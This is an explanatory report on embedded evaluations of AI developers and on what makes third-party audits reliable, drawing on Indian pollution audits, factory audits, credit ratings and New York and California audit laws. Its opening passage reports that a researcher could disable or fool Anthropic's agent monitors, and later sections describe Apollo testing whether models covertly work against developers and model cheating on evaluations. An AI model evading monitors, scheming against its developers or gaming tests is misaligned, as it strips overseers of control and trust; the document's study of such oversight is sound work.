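In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a developer, where they can see internal material. METR tried this in early 2026, before any chief executive had promised it, when one of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. METR reports that the researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

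The next exercise took place at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, and Reuters described its terms in October. The two researchers from METR and Redwood could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those affecting safeguards in use, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

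OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Keeping a detailed list of security weaknesses private is sensible, but readers can't tell how much OpenAI removed. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

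### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. According to Tom's Guide, they would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly matched the pledge, promising "employee-like access" to internal systems (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

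The case for this kind of access is that outside testers can't answer some questions by studying only the finished model. They may catch a model lying about its work, but they can't tell whether training rewarded the lie, whether earlier versions did the same, or whether anyone at the company noticed. An employee could look this up or ask a colleague.

Reuters reported that AI companies worry about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, because the same few evaluation labs assess several competitors, sometimes in the same month. It is a good reason to screen evaluators and control their devices, but a less convincing one for letting developers choose whom the evaluators interview.

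### Anthropic pays Faculty

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Faculty's staff will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this directly, citing "the importance and urgency of this work" on its blog, according to CNBC. It would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term. It was also talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to pilot parts of an embedded evaluation with their own money.

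Accenture has financial ties to Anthropic beyond the fee. Tom's Guide points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. This conflicts with an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

An accounting firm that sells a client consulting as well as an audit can lose more than the audit fee by giving a harsh opinion. The certification rules for ISO/IEC 42001 bar certification bodies from selling their clients any advice on AI management. Experiments on auditor pay give some evidence of how much results depend on who pays the auditor. Even if Faculty's evaluators are scrupulous, a reader who doubts their report can't easily rule out that the partnership influenced it.

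Anthropic has acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so it decided the form of a first arrangement itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's own assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before the pledges. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave it data on training, computing and the results of unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR took no payment and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November.

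METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to using AI, but that number is also very uncertain.

Access let METR include unreleased models when it used Anthropic's index of benchmarks. Its estimate was 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic published in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR also saw informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

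Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it considered most useful for its conclusions. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress. That analysis matters a lot because METR also reported, with little confidence, that it saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months.

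Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", but that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

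His argument is reasonable, and probably stronger here than for most audits. METR's earlier risk assessment of four developers covered only the month from 16 February to 16 March, and METR could state that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions beyond the exceptions noted in the report. Evaluators are likely to publish less of their evidence when it is more sensitive. Shareholders don't see the working papers behind a company's audit either, but the audit regulator can inspect them. No one has a comparable right to inspect METR's, so the public has to trust its judgement.

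### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and presented them partly as a way to keep its commitments under a White House accord. It promised the assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training).

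Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models covertly work against their developers. It will check four claims: that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that strong tests don't provoke it, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. This is closer to an audit than most testing of frontier models, because Apollo starts from stated claims and looks for evidence against them. It can query checkpoints and see the model's reasoning and rewards from training. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI limits this access to particular models and periods, and may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

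The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, NPR reports. If an authorised engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning from the monitoring system, for example, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

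This rule has some merit, because an auditor shouldn't publish one person's recollection as fact, and asking the company to confirm or deny it is normal practice. But the engineer knows that OpenAI may hear her story and may be able to guess who told it.

Transluce will review the tests OpenAI runs after training to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's team will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security and conflicts of interest.

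The agreement prevents Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. If the internal model deceived its users and the released ones didn't, the public report could cover only the released ones. Transluce would give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes there. That committee is therefore the only outside check on the testing of internal-only models, which embedding was supposed to open up.

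METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can decide what to look for and how to test the model, within the access OpenAI grants. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was still under discussion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October.

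Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It will monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and help improve alignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He has a point, and Goodfire would have a conflict of interest if it later evaluated models it had helped train.

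The table shows five of these arrangements, whose terms differ widely. It leaves out Goodfire's work and METR's new assessments at OpenAI, which have vaguer terms.

| Evaluator and developer | Duration | Staff | Payment | Interviews | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 3 weeks | 2 | None to METR | Some technical staff | Broad public summary. OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions |
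| METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Unclear | None | Yes | Public report. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, and METR could say so |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic pays | Promised | No settled standard |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | Unclear | Employees OpenAI authorises | Two public reports. OpenAI can redact, and Apollo can explain the effect |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | Unclear, but OpenAI approves each person | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Pre-approved researchers | Public report on released models only. OpenAI can redact, and Transluce can explain the effect |

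Evaluators gained somewhat more freedom to disclose redactions between July and November. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose them in the first OpenAI pilot, while Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers when a redaction weakens a conclusion. Readers still won't see the redacted evidence, but they'll know when to trust a favorable report less.

### The dismissals

In October, before OpenAI had announced any of these agreements, CNBC reported that the company had fired three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. It said it was finalising contracts with safety assessors and that working with independent organisations remained a core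 part of its safety work.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while talking to an evaluator in good faith. The effect on other staff is the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If many employees feel that way, even a long list of authorised interviewees won't help Apollo much, because people who expect trouble will only repeat what's already in the documents.

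### Complaints about access

Critics quickly compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's Slack messages. She asked people to imagine being an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. She said interviews matter because staff can tell researchers what they are missing.

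Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had too much say over what the assessors investigate, and could set different terms for each. Mowshowitz called the four organisations good picks and was glad that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he thought the agreements fell short of employee-level access and seemed to retreat from Altman's pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't yet on the approved list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

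Ahmad's description may well be accurate. Few outsiders have been able to query a developer's unfinished models or read the rewards from its training runs, and for some of Apollo's questions that could be much more useful than interviews. The lack of an industry standard is a weaker defence, because Altman himself made the comparison with an employee, and most employees can ask a colleague what went wrong without the company's permission. Transluce, which negotiated its own terms and hopes for broader access in 2027, says its current access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

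## Evidence on what makes third-party audits reliable

Venkatasubramanian asks whether an AI auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will stop getting work. Economists have already studied this question in Indian factories. Research on pollution audits, working conditions and credit ratings gives some idea of how much an auditor's findings depend on who pays her, what training she has had and whether anyone rechecks her work. There is much less evidence on AI audits, and most of it concerns a New York law on hiring software.

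### Certified auditors who reported false readings

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Its written rules for auditors were stricter than any that apply to AI auditors today. Each four-person team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two members needed a year's experience in environmental management. The state regulator recertified the teams every two years and could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

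Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, was enough to cover the cost of the measurements.
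- They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The college staff also made surprise visits to plants under the old system and found that the original audits were unreliable. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings put 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Many auditors had probably skipped some measurements, because plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000.

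The changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported more violations when the plant wasn't choosing and paying them. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted better auditors. The firms had the same certification in both cases, so certification can't explain the difference either.

Plants with the new audits also polluted less. Six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the study,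 it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win auditors business, and without repeat readings a plant could bribe whichever auditor it was assigned. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and reported pollution jumped immediately. That suggests the bonus helped on its own, though its timing wasn't random.

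The same team also tested whether a government could get the same result by inspecting companies more often itself, and gave preliminary findings in a report for a research funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Doubling government inspections, from about two to four a year, led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The researchers suggest that penalties were still several steps away from an inspection. Extra money may therefore be better spent on rechecking auditors than on inspecting companies more often, though the estimate is too imprecise to settle this.

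### How much of Gujarat carries over to AI

The finding on payment probably carries over well to AI, since a developer that chooses and pays its auditor has the same influence over that auditor as a textile plant has over its own. Repeat readings would be harder to adopt as a check. Two competent teams should get similar readings from the same chimney, whereas METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of 24 depending on how METR treated cheating. If a second evaluation lab disagreed with the first, that wouldn't prove that either was dishonest. The second lab would also need the same version of the model and the same access, and the developer currently decides both.

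The small number of frontier audits also makes rechecks less of a deterrent. A Gujarat team could audit 15 plants a year, with three visits to each. If it faked every reading and each visit had a one-in-five chance of a recheck, at least one fake would almost certainly be rechecked. At the same rate, an evaluation lab that published seven assessments a year would have a 21% chance of escaping rechecks entirely. Rechecks would probably have to cover at least half of frontier audits to deter faking as strongly. Random assignment would also be less effective with a handful of evaluation labs than with the 42 audit firms in Gujarat's first year.

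The regulator's power to punish plants mattered too. An honest report on a frontier model may change little if nobody can delay the release or fine the developer.

### What training and experience add

Gujarat's auditors mostly knew how to take a pollution reading. Honest AI auditors may still miss problems because they don't know what to look for, and better pay wouldn't help much with that.

The best evidence on auditor training comes from audits of working conditions. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. The study compares audits of the same factory by different teams, so a generally dangerous factory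 doesn't distort the results.

| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more in-house course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| A team member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Whole team trained in a certification standard | No clear difference |
| An auditor who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| Women and men on the team, rather than only men | 7% more |
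| Factory or its agent paid, rather than the buyer | 8% fewer |

The useful courses taught specific skills, such as interpreting national labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls. Each had a small effect, and a team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses would report about one more violation. Experience also helped, but by less each year, and the study's estimates imply that the benefit peaks after roughly eight years at the company. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn techniques on the job, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day of the audit.

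Training in a certification standard is the closest thing in the study to a course for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors. It taught auditors the rules and protocols of a scheme such as SA8000, which covers working conditions. Training the whole team rather than nobody probably changed the number of violations they found by between 6% fewer and 2% more. This fairly precise estimate is evidence against learning a standard making someone much better at finding problems. It's weaker evidence against credentials, because a course doesn't screen out weak candidates as a hard exam or an experience requirement might.

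By these estimates, it would take about four more courses to offset the effect of having the factory pay. But 8% is a small effect compared with the false readings in Gujarat. One likely reason is that buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so factories had less opportunity to look for a lenient auditor. All the audits also came from a single company, so the study can't show what happens when a factory threatens to switch to another one.

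The study's larger weakness is that nobody rechecked the factories, so it is unclear whether well-trained auditors found more real problems or just cited more trivial ones. Some audits do miss things that matter. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that received an SA8000 certificate in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

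The results on training should apply reasonably well to audits of AI governance, where auditors also interview staff and look for inconsistent records. Someone who can spot a doctored payroll could probably learn to spot a backdated safety approval. The results apply less well to tests of frontier models. The factory auditors worked through a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, while an evaluation lab often has to invent a test for a failure nobody has seen before. If specific skills matter most, an AI credential would do more good by teaching people to recognise a weak test than by teaching them the clauses of a standard.

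The finding on returning auditors is harder to apply. Short and colleagues recommend rotating them, and a newcomer might well notice something that METR staff who regularly visit Anthropic no longer see. But a newcomer could also spend the first weeks of an assessment learning how the developer's systems work. With so few evaluators, adding one new person to each team may be more practical than replacing the whole team.

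### The credit-rating agencies

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together, sold shares in the bundles and paid the agencies to rate them. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl uses the agencies as a warning about AI auditors. The government had certified the agencies, but he argues that this did little good because a bank that couldn't get the top rating from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the top rating lost market share immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

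Scholl's article is an opinion piece, but Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies that support the part about payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, at one rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings of bundled debt judged it more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them. The size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. The second study is better evidence about payment because two teams at one agency could differ in skill as well as incentives.

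The accounting precedent suggests that a government licence may not keep AI auditors honest. A licence deters bad work only if the auditor believes they could lose it, and governments may hesitate to withdraw one when there are few alternatives. Scholl claims that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because they worry about leaving too few. Even fewer organisations can test frontier models, so a government would probably hesitate more to withdraw their licences.

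Scholl also sees a problem with assigning assessors at random, as reformers proposed for the rating agencies. If developers can't choose their assessor, assessors have less reason to compete by inventing better tests. That is a real drawback, but Gujarat's bonus got auditors to compete on accuracy instead, by paying them more if they were more accurate than their rivals. AI auditors could compete this way only if someone could establish which of them was right.

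Reforms of this kind are rare. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### What the older ISO standards can't settle

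ISO/IEC 42001 belongs to the same family of standards as ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO 14001, for environmental management. Duflo and colleagues list ISO 14001 certification among the markets where the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did.

Many studies examine how standards like these affect companies' finances, operations and compliance with the law. According to Short and colleagues, this literature is based on the assumption that private auditors play a central role, but it offers little insight into how they play it. If certified factories turned out to break fewer environmental laws, that might be because well-run factories are more likely to seek a certificate. Even if certification did improve them, the benefit might come from the months of preparation, with the auditor only confirming it. This research could therefore support the case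 for adopting ISO/IEC 42001, but customers couldn't learn from it how often the auditors miss something serious.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, but it does not require the auditors to hold a credential. Since July 2023, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required employers to have such a tool audited no more than a year before using it, publish information about the audit, and notify candidates. The city's rules define the audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor", as quoted in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*.

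The auditor has to calculate the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

The ratio is easy to calculate, but the rules leave harder decisions to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't specify whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. The rules also don't settle how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. If recruiters corrected the tool's recommendations and interviewed equal shares of men and women, an auditor who examined only the tool might report a ratio of 0.75, while one who examined the whole decision might report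 a ratio of 1, and both could claim to have followed the rules.

Some auditors also do much more than the law requires. The criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which draw on practical experience of bias testing, add a review of company governance and a risk assessment. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, instead built software to run the tests the law requires. They work for Eticas, which sells bias audits, so they have an interest in the result. The difficulties they discuss include the reliability of the data and which demographic groups the tests cover. If software can do the required arithmetic, an auditor's skill lies mostly in judging whether the data are good enough to use, and the law doesn't require auditors to prove they have that skill.

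*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues, who found only nineteen audits published in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so it's hard to know how many audits were missing.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A summary reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog, reports that the city department responsible had trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, adds that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department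 had missed, while the department had found one.

The Comptroller also criticised how the department reviewed the bias audits. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt describe those reviews as inadequate and report that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If the department starts reading the audits closely, its findings could become the first good evidence of how competent the auditors are.

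So far, New York's experience is better evidence about employers and regulators than about auditors. Certifying auditors wouldn't have helped where no audit took place, and the number of missing audits doesn't show whether certified auditors, such as those at BABL AI, did better work than others. Frontier developers would find it harder to hide a missing audit, because there are few such developers and each release gets a lot of attention. But a regulator may not know about models that a developer uses only internally, as with undisclosed hiring tools in New York.

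### Early tests of AI audit methods

Testing whether certified AI auditors are more reliable requires a method that two auditors can both apply. Davis and colleagues found more than 28 approaches among the papers that proposed a way to audit AI systems. Only 29% of the papers in their review dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal AI, the categories closest to frontier models. The review excluded the ISO and IEEE standards themselves, so it provides no evidence on whether auditors trained in those standards work more consistently.

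*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually detailed assessment method. It specifies whom the assessor should interview and what to ask, and includes a table of good practices for grading the system and a template for the report. The researchers tried the method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers concluded that the method was usable in different organisations and could uncover problems specific to each system.

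Those results are encouraging, but the team that designed the method also ran both trials. The six interviews added an outside view, though Kim and colleagues describe it as shallower. Neither the trials nor the interviews show whether an accountant or a housing specialist could learn the method and find the same problems. To test that, the researchers could train two groups of newcomers, have them assess the same system separately and compare their reports. The results would be most relevant to ordinary business and government software, since assessing a housing tool doesn't require anything like the week or two of work METR does to find out what a frontier model can do.

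### Where a credential could make a difference

None of this research on AI compares certified auditors with uncertified ones, so the case for AI credentials rests on evidence from other industries, which only partly supports it. Skills training seems to help auditors find somewhat more problems, so a credential that required such training might do the same. A credential alone didn't stop auditors from hiding what they found. In Gujarat, stopping this took changes to how auditors were paid and assigned and how their work was checked.

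Credentials and checks may still work better together. One explanation Duflo and colleagues give for their results is that auditors under the new system had more to lose if the regulator decertified them. Auditors under the old system could also lose their certification, but nobody repeated their readings. Similarly, the threat of losing a certificate for bad work should deter an AI auditor more if somebody regularly checks the work.

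A fairly cheap experiment could test whether the certificates reflect skill. Researchers could write a realistic report on a model evaluation, plant a serious fault in it, such as a test with too few older applicants to reveal age discrimination, and ask certified and uncertified auditors with similar experience to review it. If 70% of the certified auditors and 50% of the others noticed the fault, the study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. IEEE's register alone has about 240 entries. To find out whether the certification course caused the difference, the researchers would have to decide at random who took it first. The experiment wouldn't show whether certified auditors would report the fault when the developer was paying them, because the participants would have no client to lose.

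## Laws on who may audit AI

Gujarat licensed its pollution auditors but rarely checked their work, and licensing did little good. California has begun to regulate AI auditors, so far focusing more on who they are than on whether their findings are right. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 requires anyone who does certain AI audits to register with the state. SB 813 lets auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks apply for status as an independent verification organisation (IVO). AB 1405 suits firms that already audit procedures, especially accountants, while SB 813 gives evaluation labs a better chance to demonstrate their abilities. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

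### Compulsory registration

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) applies to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer promised in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability, an audit of whether it ran those tests would probably count as a covered audit. The hacking test itself probably wouldn't, because it measures the model rather than the developer's controls. Much of what evaluation labs do therefore seems to fall outside the law.

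From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Working for free is no way round this, since the ban covers conducting an audit as well as selling one. An applicant has to file:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws it audits against
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
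- a description of itself and its services in no more than 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which cites the audit standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The agency publishes what the auditor files, along with a registration number that the auditor must display in its advertising.

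AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to pass an exam, hold a degree or have a minimum amount of experience. Someone with CertiProf's $150 certificate and someone with PECB's senior grade could both list their credentials, and the law doesn't require the agency to verify either. The registry must also carry a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Britain's requirements for company auditors are much stricter.

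The operating procedure could still be useful. An auditor who advertises that her bias test is 95% accurate would have to explain how she knows, and customers could compare her explanation with a competitor's. The agency can also adopt further professional standards on competence and independence, so it may be able to require experience later without a new law.

### Independence, reports and removal

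A registered auditor can't audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count. The auditor also can't judge its own work, for instance by auditing a monitoring system it built for the developer. It can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer in a job closely involved with the subject of the audit. The team must collectively have the skills the audit requires.

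Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. Earlier drafts would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. Under the final version, an auditor could start negotiating for a job days after signing a favourable report. A year's ban might deter some of the few people who can test frontier models from becoming auditors, but without one, auditors who hope to work for the developer later have a reason to be lenient.

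The auditor's report has to cover the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, and whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess and any gaps in access. That would be an improvement on reports that omit these limitations. However, the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state.

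The report must also suggest how to fix each deficiency, where appropriate. Auditors who certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 are not allowed to do this. A certification body that wanted to sell both kinds of audit would probably have to keep them separate, or rely on the words "where appropriate" to leave out the suggestions.

The agency must let people report misconduct online, and it may investigate those reports. It can remove an auditor who commits a violation from the registry and refer them to the state's attorney general, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and can't punish employees who report them.

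AB 1405 doesn't provide for routine inspections or for surprise repeat tests like Gujarat's. If an auditor skipped half the checks and gave the developer a clean report, the people most likely to know would be the auditor's staff and the developer's. The developer has little reason to complain, and the whistleblower protection covers only the auditor's employees.

Registration may also be expensive for small auditors. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the whole estimate, each auditor would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year if 100 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 if 1,000 did. The legislature could subsidise the scheme, and the final version may cost less, but a freelance auditor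 has more reason to worry about the fee than a large firm does.

### The separate route for accountants

Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California still have to register, but AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's rules. Those rules include the state's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's standards for attestation, in which an accountant reports on someone else's claim. Accountants can also use their usual form of report if it covers the subjects AB 1405 requires.

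This is also how accountants satisfy the requirement that an audit team have suitable expertise. An accounting firm must therefore meet the AICPA's general duty of professional competence, rather than pass a test of its knowledge of AI. A firm that took the duty seriously would hire machine-learning specialists or turn the work down, but a less careful firm could send staff who are good at checking approvals and don't understand the model.

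In return, accountants face a regulator with more power over them. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. An accountant without a licence loses most of her business, whereas an evaluation lab removed from the AI registry could still test models. The deterrent is therefore stronger for accountants, provided the board has staff who can tell a bad AI audit from a good one.

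### The voluntary designation in SB 813

SB 813 comes closer to requiring auditors to understand AI. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant for independent verification organization (IVO) status must submit evidence of its competence and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has staff with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

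METR could submit its time-horizon method, its published data and its record of past assessments. A firm whose staff had only passed multiple-choice exams would have much less to submit. On paper, SB 813 is therefore the first rule described so far that would reward an evaluation lab for its main strength.

How much it rewards them depends on criteria that the agency hasn't written. "Sufficient technical expertise" could mean a team that has found serious flaws in frontier models, or a team with one computer science graduate. The expertise needed could also vary by risk. Evaluators may need to know about subjects such as privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, according to guidelines by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues, reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI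 from killing us all. No pressure*. Few organisations could cover them all. Designations for particular risks would be more informative to customers than general ones, but SB 813 doesn't require the agency to offer them.

Evaluation labs may have trouble meeting the independence criterion. An IVO should have no "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses, but METR relies on developers for free computing and for access to unreleased models. If the agency treated access as dependence, hardly any frontier evaluator would qualify, so it will presumably have to distinguish the access an audit needs from favours a developer could withdraw as punishment.

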